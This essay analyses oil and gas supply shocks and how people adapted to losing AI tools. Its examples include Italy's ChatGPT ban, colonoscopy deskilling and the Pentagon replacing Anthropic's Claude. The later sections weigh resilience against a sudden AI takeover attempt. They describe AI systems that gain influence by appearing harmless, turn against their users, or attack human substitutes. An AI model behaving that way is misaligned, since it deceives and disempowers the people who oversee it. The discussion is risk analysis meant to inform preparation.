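About 15 million barrels a day (mb/d) of crude passed through the strait before the war. Brookings estimated that the flow fell to 2.5 mb/d at first and to 1.5 mb/d once the American blockade began. Two lasting offsets made up for 6.4 mb/d of the loss. Pipelines across Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could carry an extra 5.7 mb/d to ports outside the strait, and the world had already been producing about 0.7 mb/d more than it used.

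The temporary offsets came from three stocks. Russia had been storing oil on idle tankers because American sanctions made it hard to sell. When the United States relaxed those sanctions, this oil supplied 1.6 mb/d until the end of April. A similar Iranian store at sea supplied 1.3 mb/d until the end of May. IEA members had agreed in March to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, three quarters of them crude, which added 2.5 mb/d until 9 July.

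The table puts these estimates together, in mb/d.

| Period | Crude lost | Lasting offsets | Temporary offsets | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to mid-April | 12.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Late April | 13.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| May | 13.5 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| June to early July | 13.5 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| From mid-July | 13.5 | 6.4 | 0 | 7.1 |

The gap of 7.1 million barrels a day would have been about 16 percent of the world's crude trade. Brookings expected that Brent could reach $120 a barrel if the strait stayed closed, and nearly $150 once traders saw the buffers running out. The head of the IEA warned that markets could enter a "red zone" in July and August.

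The table shows how a buffer can be mistaken for substitution. In late April the world was losing 13.5 mb/d of crude, more than an eighth of its total oil supply. Suppose oil then cost 60 percent more than before the war. Dividing the loss by the price increase would give an elasticity of about −0.23, which would suggest that users were fairly flexible. But users had to give up only about 1.7 percent of supply, which gives an elasticity of about −0.03. The first figure is wrong because it counts oil from storage as oil that people had learned to do without.

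The mistake would become visible only when the stocks ran out. Users would then suddenly have to cut their oil use by four times as much as in late April, even though the closure of the strait had not worsened.

Some of the lasting offsets also took time. Saudi exports from Yanbu, the Red Sea port at the end of the country's pipeline, were 2 mb/d before the war and took until early June to exceed 5 mb/d. That gain of just over 3 mb/d was less than Brookings had counted on. Stocks and oil already at sea must therefore have covered more of the loss in the first weeks than the table suggests. New pipelines will take longer still. Gulf countries are expected to spend $20 to $30 billion on them over the next four or five years.

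### Why the damage was smaller than people feared

Brooks argues that there was never a good case for $200 oil. Ordinary elasticities implied a peak of about $125, roughly where Brent peaked. Trade also adapted faster than pessimists assumed. South Korea lost much of its Saudi oil in April but bought more from Canada and elsewhere, so its total imports barely fell. Brooks rejects the objection that peace talks or stocks kept prices down, noting that there were no talks in March and oil still did not stay above $125.

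The evidence from March is weaker than Brooks suggests. Stocks were then at their fullest and tankers that had sailed before the war were still unloading, so the buffer explanation also predicts a low price.

Brooks's estimate also assumes that users had to cut consumption by the full 10 mb/d lost, but they cut it by about 5 mb/d in the second quarter. With an elasticity of −0.15, a cut of that size would have raised the price only to about $99. The peak of about $125 fits an elasticity closer to −0.09, although fear of worse shortages probably also pushed up the price. Brooks was right about the price partly because he overestimated both the size of the elasticity and the cut in consumption, and these errors offset each other.

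Rerouting helped South Korea but did not increase the total supply of oil. If Canada sends more to Korea, another customer gets less, unless Canada produces more. Brooks accepts this and says that rerouting spread the shock across more countries. Spreading the shock can still reduce the total damage, because many small cuts in supply do less harm than one large cut. The example itself is somewhat doubtful, since Energy Connects lists South Korea among the countries whose crude imports had dropped sharply by April.

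The Council on Foreign Relations' *Crude Calculations*, from August, credits the prewar surplus, emergency stocks, pipelines and American shale oil, but also the response of demand, which it treats as the real surprise. Its main example is China, which cut its seaborne crude imports by more than 5 million barrels per day, or over 40 percent.

However, China must have covered a good part of its import cut with stored oil rather than by consuming less. It had bought huge amounts of oil for storage in the months before the war, and the IEA attributes the import cut to both these stocks and lower use. World consumption was only 5 mb/d lower in the second quarter than a year earlier. If China alone had used 5 mb/d less, consumption in the rest of the world would not have fallen at all, despite queues and shortages across Asia.

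American exports raise a similar problem. They reached a record 13.1 mb/d in May, almost a quarter more than a year earlier. Some of this was new production, but some came from company and government stocks.

The IEA's later figures allow a rough estimate of how much each explanation contributed. 崔 (2026) reports in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* that stocks had fallen by 462 million barrels since the start of the war, even after rising by 52 million in October. By the end of September, they must therefore have fallen by about 514 million barrels, an average of 2.4 mb/d over seven months.

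| What made up for the 8 mb/d fall in supply, March to September | mb/d |
|---|---|
| Lower consumption (average of the second and third quarters) | 4.4 |
| Oil from stocks | 2.4 |
| Remainder, probably the surplus that went into storage a year earlier | 1.2 |

By this estimate, lower consumption made up for slightly more than half of the loss, which supports Brooks and the Council on Foreign Relations against the view that the world was only buying time. But stocks mattered more at the beginning, falling by 3.8 mb/d in the first three months and by only about 1.3 mb/d from June to September. Without them, users would have had to cut back almost twice as much in the spring, when they had the least time to prepare.

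The price jump that Brookings feared in July did not happen, which is the best evidence against the strongest version of the buffer argument. But the buffers had not run out. More oil passed through the strait in late June because of the memorandum. After the fighting resumed, the IEA estimated that Gulf exports had dropped below their June peak but that several buffers were still working. Stocks kept falling until September, and governments were still releasing emergency diesel in November. Exports recovered before stocks ran out, so no one could observe how users would manage without them.

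Gulf producers also worked hard to keep selling oil. Roubini writes in *oil shocks are no longer so shocking* that OPEC members learned after the 1970s that using oil as a weapon can harm the country that does it. Saudi Arabia took part in the 1973 cuts, but in 2026 it was sending as much oil as it could through its pipeline.

In October, the columnist Wolf (2026) wrote in *How much longer can the world absorb the Iran war shock?* that the disruption had been "surprisingly manageable so far", but doubted that this could last. The market has since improved. The IEA expects supply to exceed demand in the fourth quarter, for the first time since the war began, and by a wider margin in 2027. But the improvement depends on tankers continuing to make dangerous trips at night, which analysts consider too expensive to keep up for long.

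The dispute also matters for policy on Russian oil. Brooks thinks that Western governments avoided blocking Russian oil exports in 2022 because they feared a price spike, and that the closure has proved the fear exaggerated. This resembles the German debate about Russian gas. The closure shows that the world can lose a large amount of oil without a catastrophic price increase. But the world entered 2026 with 8.2 billion barrels in storage and a large surplus, and a government that blocked Russian oil now would start with smaller stocks.

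### Who went without

About 80 percent of the oil shipped through the strait had gone to Asia, and Asian countries felt the shortage first. By 10 March, ten days after the war began, motorcyclists in Hanoi were queuing for petrol. Asian households also depend on the Gulf for liquefied petroleum gas, which many use for cooking.

Diesel and jet fuel were harder to replace than crude in general. Asia Times explains that Gulf crude is especially suitable for making these fuels and that refineries cannot easily switch to other types. It names South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan and Australia as particularly vulnerable, and reports that prices in some markets rose by as much as 200 percent. The world's total oil supply does not show this kind of shortage, much as the total number of car parts would not have shown the missing transmissions in 2011.

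Benchmark prices also understate what Asian buyers paid. Freight to Asia rose more than fivefold, to as much as $37 a barrel. The increase alone could add around $30 to the cost of a barrel, more than the roughly $26 by which Brent exceeded its pre-war price in early December.

Poorer countries had less money to outbid others. Fuel prices in Nigeria rose by nearly 50 percent, and in Bangladesh the war worsened both the trade balance and the government's deficit. When these countries buy less, the fall appears in world statistics as lower demand, just as it would if people had switched to electric cars. The IEA attributes weak demand in the autumn partly to electric cars and better fuel economy, but also to high prices and missing deliveries from the Gulf. The 4.4 mb/d therefore includes a great deal of hardship as well as some real substitution.

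Europe's main difficulty with oil was jet fuel, most of which it had imported from the Middle East. Here existing refineries did find a substitute within months. European refineries turned a record share of each barrel into jet fuel, American refineries produced record amounts of it, and West African exports of it nearly doubled.

The closure also cut off about a fifth of the world's LNG, and the pipelines that take oil around the strait cannot carry it. Europe had been getting only 12 to 14 percent of its LNG from Qatar through the strait. It also receives gas by pipeline from Norway and elsewhere, so it lost a much smaller share of its gas supply than Germany did in 2022. But it had to compete for the remaining cargoes with Asian buyers who had lost more, and by late May gas prices had risen more sharply than crude prices. In its worst scenario, Capital Economics expected European gas to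 reach €120 per megawatt-hour, still below the price in December 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine.

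## What happens when people lose access to AI tools

Nobody has yet lost all AI at once, so the direct evidence comes from narrower cases: a month-long ban on one chatbot, doctors working without a detection tool, and the US government's removal of one supplier's models. Most of these losses were brief or partial, and the earlier ones happened when people used AI far less than in late 2026. People either switched to another AI or went back to human work, and the two responses take very different amounts of time.

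### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and Italians regained access four weeks later. The ban came suddenly, so economists could compare Italian programmers with those in nearby countries before and after it. They used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which publicly records much of their activity.

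In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software. The difference then disappeared. Meanwhile, more Italians searched for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and more used the anonymising network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably lost time finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before. If so, the recovery doesn't show that they could replace ChatGPT, because they had regained access to it.

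The initial drop is also uncertain. Releases are rare, and neither broader measures of output nor the output of users without an affiliation changed significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and finds no significant change in overall output over the first four working days. Italians did become about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or request) on a given day. But less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two days. ChatGPT may have been giving them faulty code that took time to fix, or just distracting them.

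A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer drop in output. It tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, measuring output by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes. It found that the ban reduced Italian output by 6.4 percent. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2 percent and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant change.

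The estimated weekly losses were about 8, 3, 1 and 7 percent. Each estimate is imprecise, but the losses did not shrink steadily, so there is little sign that programmers learned to manage without ChatGPT within the month.

The two research teams disagree about beginners, partly because they define them differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count everyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as beginners, about half of their sample. Bonabi and colleagues also argue that four days are too few to capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues get similar results when they use only the first week of the ban. Their estimate is still the better guide to the effect of losing a tool for a month.

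They also checked whether programmers had switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that the chatbots Bard and Claude were available during the ban, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes lines of code, kept working. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in other projects. Bonabi and colleagues see no evidence of substantial switching. The difference is well within the margin of error, though a smaller fall in the projects Copilot fully supported is what one would expect if a few people had switched.

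ChatGPT was only four months old when Italy banned it, and most of the people who lost it had been programming without it the previous autumn. The 6.4 percent is also an average that includes programmers who had never used ChatGPT and others who kept using it through a VPN. The loss must have been larger for someone who relied on it and stopped using it.

Outages would be a cleaner test, because a VPN doesn't help when the service itself is down, but no study seems to have used an outage to measure lost output. The closest is *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who had to do without language models. Diaries can show how people experience the loss and what they try instead, but they are a poor measure of how much less people produce.

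### Doctors who had used AI and then worked without it

People who lose AI tools can fall back on their own skills only if they still have them. The best-known evidence that people may lose these skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists look for adenomas, which are growths in the colon that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work.

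In a study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI polyp-detection software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI after the software arrived with those from the three months before. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648, a relative drop of about a fifth. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

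The study did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the periods before and after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a change in the mix of patients, the season or some other trend could also explain the drop. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found it only in this study.

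A later Norwegian trial did not find the effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Share of colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
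|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. AI had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they had less reason to rely on it. The trial was also so small that its margin of error for experienced doctors overlaps with the Polish study's. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

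AI may even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted training improved the quality of trainees' later work, though it covered only six endoscopists.

It is therefore still unclear whether a few months of AI use weakens a doctor's skills. Even if the Polish result is right, the doctors kept working and still found most of the adenomas they would have found before. They had learned the job without AI and kept doing part of it that way, which may not be true of people who have left a task to AI for years.

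### How the US government replaced Anthropic

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. According to PBS, most agencies had to stop immediately, but the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already relied on the technology.

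Civilian agencies mostly switched quickly. Defense One (2026) reports that the State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and gave staff with their own Claude-based tools until 6 March to switch. GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. The health department pointed its employees to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had been using Anthropic's tools to write code. A spokesman told FedScoop that they now used OpenAI's and Google's tools and that the change had "proceeded easily".

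The Pentagon took much longer. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, later called it a mistake to have relied on a single model.

| Date in 2026 | Event at the Pentagon | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | A memo gives units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products | 7 |
| 17 March | The chief AI officer expects to need over a month just to start replacing Claude in operations in Iran | 18 |
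| 8 June | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI are still in testing | 101 |
| 10 September | Michael says about 90 percent of classified work has moved | 195 |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

CBS News reports that the March memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Breaking Defense (2026) found a second, almost identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from 2 to 29 September. iNews24, a South Korean news site that carried the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

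The Pentagon found a new supplier quickly, with OpenAI announcing a deal within hours of the order, according to Fortune (2026). But as in the gas dispute of 2009, companies could sign contracts long before they could deliver. According to Scientific American, technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could handle classified data. Staff also had to change their habits, because they had spent months learning what kinds of mistakes Claude makes, and every model makes different ones.

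In March, a specialist who had helped the military adopt chatbots told reporters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). The whole change took a little over seven months. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs and the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, moved even earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael as saying in September that this had happened "months ago". As with German gas, people who worked with the old supply had overestimated how long it would take to replace.

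It is harder to tell how well the new models work, because nobody has published a measurement that would settle it. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both had an interest in saying so, since Michael defended the decision in public and Palantir sells the system. In March, by contrast, staff and contractors had called Claude superior to the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up (The Star, 2026, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude*).

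The Pentagon also kept using Claude in most systems, including in operations in Iran, until another model was ready, much as Russian gas kept flowing to Germany through the spring and summer of 2022. If Anthropic had switched off its models on 27 February, the Pentagon would have gone weeks or months without an approved replacement in classified systems.

A few staff went back to working by hand. One official told reporters in March that people were using Microsoft Excel for some tasks Claude had done, such as searching large data sets, and called the change wasteful. The official gave no figures, so this shows only that the work was still possible. It is the episode's one clear example of people, rather than another AI, taking over from Claude.

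The government mostly found new suppliers of AI rather than substitutes for it, and used about as much AI as before. It could do this because the order applied to only one company and that company's rivals were eager to sell. If an event disabled every leading model, only methods like the official's spreadsheet would remain.

### What makes AI easier or harder to replace

The simple formula from the first section gives a rough idea of how replaceable ChatGPT was in 2023. If the elasticity of substitution is 1 or less, losing all of an input reduces output to zero. Italian programmers could still work without ChatGPT, but their output fell by about 6 percent. If the ban had been complete and ChatGPT had accounted for 1 percent of the value of their inputs, the elasticity would have been about 1.2. With a share of 3 percent, it would have been about 1.9. Nobody knows the true share, because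 most people used ChatGPT free of charge. VPNs also kept the ban from being complete, so the true elasticity may have been lower.

An organisation can easily replace an AI supplier if it has prepared to use rival models. Michael wanted contracts with all the leading companies for this reason, telling Fortune that "I need redundancy". Now that the Pentagon has approved several models, it should be able to drop one much faster than it dropped Claude. The approvals it needed in 2026 resemble the tests that delayed carmakers in replacing Nexperia's chips. In both cases a similar product existed from the start, and most of the time went into checking that it was safe.

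Someone who types questions into a chatbot can switch to another the same afternoon, but AI that is built into other tools is harder to replace. A new model can be just as capable and still do much less if it lacks the same features and connections. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features more than weak models, since the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work did not let users build AI agents or connect the AI to their email.

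How much a firm can produce after losing AI depends on how many workers it still has. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and produce 100 units, and AI then raises output per worker by two thirds. One firm keeps its output the same and cuts its staff to 60. The other keeps its staff and produces more. The table shows what happens if both lose AI and their workers return to their old pace. The last column assumes that the workers have also lost a fifth of their skill, about the same as the drop in the Polish study.

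| | Staff | Output with AI | Output without AI | Output without AI and with a fifth less skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that cut its staff | 60 | 100 | 60 | 48 |
| Firm that kept its staff | 100 | 167 | 100 | 80 |

Both firms lose 40 percent of their output at first. The firm that kept its staff can still produce as much as it did before AI, but the other can produce only 60 percent of that amount until it hires and trains 40 people. If the product is something like payroll or medical records, whether a firm can still meet its pre-AI demand matters more than the percentage of output it lost.

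*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes how an organisation can end up like the first firm. AI produces plausible work, so managers conclude that they no longer need the people who used to do it. They hire fewer beginners, and nobody learns from the experienced staff, who gradually leave. Those staff take with them what Rohde calls institutional memory, the knowledge of how the organisation's systems developed and why they work as they do. The organisation doesn't notice the loss because output stays high as long as the AI keeps running.

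Rohde builds a theory from other people's research and offers no new data on how often this happens. Part of the support comes from a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their own large projects when they used AI. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The trial is still useful because one of its explanations for the slowdown was that the models did not use unwritten knowledge the programmers had built up over years. If newer models can manage without that knowledge, firms have less reason to pay people to maintain it, so improvements in AI could make it harder to replace with people.

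Written procedures can preserve only the part of this knowledge that someone has thought to write down. People also need to practice them. In 2009, Sofia's heating company was supposed to have oil ready for an emergency, but it still took almost a week to switch to it. A hospital's paper forms for computer failures will be more useful if the nurses have filled them in before.

After people lose AI, they can relearn skills, hire staff and rewrite procedures, so substitution becomes easier with each month, as the Le Chatelier principle suggests. But each year of reliance before the loss may leave them further behind when they start. Studies of German gas users or Italian programmers cannot show this effect of long reliance, because gas users do not forget how to burn oil the way people forget a trade, and the programmers had used ChatGPT for only four months.

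The problem could become most severe in software. Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT in 2023 could still read their own projects, because they had written most of the code themselves. Rohde notes that, by Anthropic's account, AI had written about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. People can review such code and learn how it works, but a team that has let AI write and maintain a large system for years would have to do that before fixing it, probably while the system was failing. Hiring more programmers would help only slowly, since they would have to learn the same code and nobody on the team could explain it.

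## Whether arguments for resilience to AI assume time to adapt

Some writers expect society to adapt to the harm AI causes, while others see dependence on AI as a danger in itself. Most have slow change in mind, few discuss a sudden takeover attempt in detail, and none argues in terms of elasticities. The resilience argument holds that people would adapt, so dependence would not make a takeover much easier. This claim goes further than the works it draws on.

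### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Electric power had little effect on measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. This includes steps taken in advance, such as building early warning systems and protecting infrastructure.

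They discuss takeover mainly to explain why they doubt it. They reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI could become vastly more capable in a short time. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect organisations to test AI in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and they want people to keep it from gaining much power. Their argument therefore relies on slow adoption and careful control to stop an attack early, not on people replacing AI within days of one.

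In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on what society does to protect itself. They point out that defenders have long used automated tools to find software flaws on a scale no human could match, but that attackers had the advantage for a while in the early internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. An AI system attempting a takeover wouldn't have to wait for slow adoption either.

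Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define resilience as the capacity to adapt. One of their examples is loss of control to AI decision-makers as institutions hand over more and more decisions. They propose that government agencies remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as antitrust agencies act against companies that harm consumers. This assumes the agencies still have the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent. They note that measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood.

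Helen Toner considers a shorter period in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. When the most advanced AI models gain a dangerous ability, it usually takes months or a few years before models that anyone can run have it too. Toner calls this an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to strengthen defences, for example by helping power companies prepare for cyberattacks. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would help against takeover by AI itself.

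### The case against dependence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that dependence on AI is dangerous even if no AI system ever rebels. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its citizens with AI has less reason to listen to those citizens, so people could gradually and permanently lose their influence.

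Kulveit and colleagues contrast this gradual scenario with an abrupt takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They therefore have little bearing on what happens if AI suddenly stops working.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slow build-up to a sudden failure. AI systems that seek influence first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. Society comes to rely on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once. The systems then have less reason to behave as intended, and a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack could set off a rapid series of failures. Christiano finds it hard to see how people without AI could withstand this unless they had made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to reduce their dependence. *Dimensional Characterization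 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which small disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the problem to switching AI off. An organisation may have the legal right and physical means to shut down a system, yet hesitate because it has no workable alternative. The pressure to keep the system running grows as medicine, finance or transport comes to rely on it more.

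### The objection from time

Christiano comes closest to the objection that resilience takes too long, but doesn't spell it out. It has three steps:

1. People replace most of a lost input slowly.
2. A takeover attempt could succeed within days or weeks of people losing the help of AI.
3. Evidence that societies adapted over months or years therefore does not show that they could adapt in time to stop such an attempt.

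The gas, oil and car-parts cases support the claim that adaptation is slow, at least for deep cuts. People can adapt to shallow cuts much faster, as German households did when they turned down their heating in March 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption also supports the claim, although they do not use it this way. If an organisation needs years to rebuild its work around AI, it probably can't return to its old methods in a week, just as a factory designed for electric motors could not have gone back to steam overnight.

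Germany adapted to the gas cutoff within months, which shows that substitution can work well even in the short run when the cut is moderate. But after a sudden loss of AI, even months may be too long to wait for substitutes.

Nobody knows how fast a takeover attempt would be. Christiano writes of a rapid cascade but doesn't say whether it would take hours or weeks. The time available to adapt runs from when people lose the help of AI to when the outcome is settled, so it can be short even after years of preparation. An attacker could also choose when to act. Russia made most of its gas cuts in summer, but an attacker trying to do the most damage would wait for January. If people instead switched AI off because they suspected an attempt, they could choose which systems to switch off first, though probably in a hurry.

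If an attempt could be that fast, the slow cases don't support the argument for resilience, but that doesn't show that society would fail. By one estimate, for example, Slovakia still produced at least four fifths of its normal output during the 2009 gas cutoff.

The objection also applies mainly to adaptation that begins after the loss. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) distinguishes coping, which preserves a system as it is, from adapting, which changes it. Some measures that Bernardi and colleagues recommend, such as backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid, help with coping from the first hour. These measures also take time to prepare, but people can do that before an attack. Finland had prepared for a gas cutoff in this way by 2009, and Bulgaria had not.

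So the arguments for resilience do assume time to adapt, but some of that time can come before the attempt. Opinions differ on how well society is using it. In slides for a talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers the question of how prepared we are for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested".

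Preparation also works best against dangers that people can foresee. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* stresses that policymakers will have to react nimbly to effects that nobody could predict. They can only start reacting once those effects appear, so the objection that resilience assumes time to adapt is strongest in these cases.

### What losing AI might cost

The formula used for gas can show how the loss depends on the time available to adapt. The table assumes, for illustration, that AI accounts for 10 percent of spending. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that Americans used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours in August 2024. Share of working hours is not the same as share of spending, but the estimate suggests that 10 percent would have been much too high at the time.

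| Depth of the cut | Output lost at an elasticity of 0.05 | Output lost at 0.5 | Output lost at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% | 7% |
| 90% | 89% | 47% | 21% |

A 20 percent cut might follow from losing one large supplier, and a 90 percent cut from losing nearly all of them. An elasticity of 0.05 is a guess at how easily people could substitute for AI in the first days. The two higher elasticities represent how easily they might do so after months or years, and both are above the corrected long-run estimates for energy.

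A moderate elasticity of substitution protects output much less as dependence on AI grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 90 percent cut in AI reduces output by 8 percent if AI's share of spending is 1 percent, but by 47 percent if its share is 10 percent. At an elasticity of 0.05, the same cut reduces output by almost nine tenths at either share.

The formula probably exaggerates the damage from the deepest cuts. With an elasticity of 1 or less, it implies that losing all AI would reduce output to zero, yet people ran economies without modern AI only a few years ago. They could presumably do so again, with lower output, if they still had the skills, staff and older equipment, though this becomes less certain with each year of reliance on AI.

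Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes that workers and machines remain available and that prices direct the remaining AI to its most valuable uses. If AI runs payment and ordering systems, prices may stop working when people most need them. In the earlier example of five factories, distributing gas at random doubled the loss. Workers may also stay at home if the police or food deliveries fail. An AI system attempting a takeover could also attack whatever people were using to replace it, which estimates from energy markets cannot capture because gas does not react to what its users do.

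Annual output is also a poor measure of a short crisis, because the attempt could be over before much of a year's production was lost. The same was true of Slovakia's two weeks without gas.

### Slow attempts and warnings

An attempt that took months, or gave clear warning, would give people time to adapt, as Germany had. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to show their flaws in minor tasks, which would lead their owners to shut them down and redesign them. Christiano also expects early failures, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. But if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay to reduce their dependence on AI.

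A warning helps only if someone acts on it. Bulgaria had a brief gas cutoff in 2006 and was still unprepared for another in 2009. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical response in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. Automatic limits can shorten this sequence by stopping a system at the first sign of danger, before anyone understands the cause.

A slow attempt may also weaken the substitutes that people would need. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly describes individual choices that each make it slightly harder to act without AI. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thinks overreliance is extremely difficult to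 reverse once institutions have built it in. None of these sources measures how fast people lose the ability to work without AI, but they suggest that another ten years before an attempt would help only if people used the time to maintain alternatives.

Rohde describes a hidden loss of skills in firms. If it spread through a whole economy, a government that looked only at productivity would think the economy was becoming stronger.

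### Whether rival AI systems would still work

If one company's AI turned against people, they might use another's. With five suppliers of equal size, losing one would cut supply by 20 percent. In the table, a cut of that size lowers output by no more than 10 percent, even at the lowest elasticity. If the other four had spare computing capacity, the cut would be smaller, just as extra Norwegian gas reduced Germany's shortage. The Pentagon has prepared for such a loss by approving several models.

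Narayanan and Kapoor want to preserve this kind of variety. They warn that when many applications rely on the same model, attackers can exploit one flaw in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They accept that releasing models openly, which is one way to increase variety, could make superintelligent AI harder to control, if such AI is possible.

Several suppliers are of little use if they all fail together. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems with the same models, data, instructions or operating conditions can make the same errors. Dung and Mai similarly argue that combining several AI safety methods helps only to the extent that they don't all fail under the same conditions. Rival systems may also rely on the same data centres, chips and networks. There seems to be no good estimate of how likely these systems are to fail at once.

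People might also be afraid to use the systems that still worked. If one company's AI had just attacked its users, a government might shut down similar systems until it knew why, which could turn a 20 percent cut into a 90 percent cut. To avoid this, the government would need to develop a quick way to check which systems were safe before the crisis began.

### Lost output and lost control

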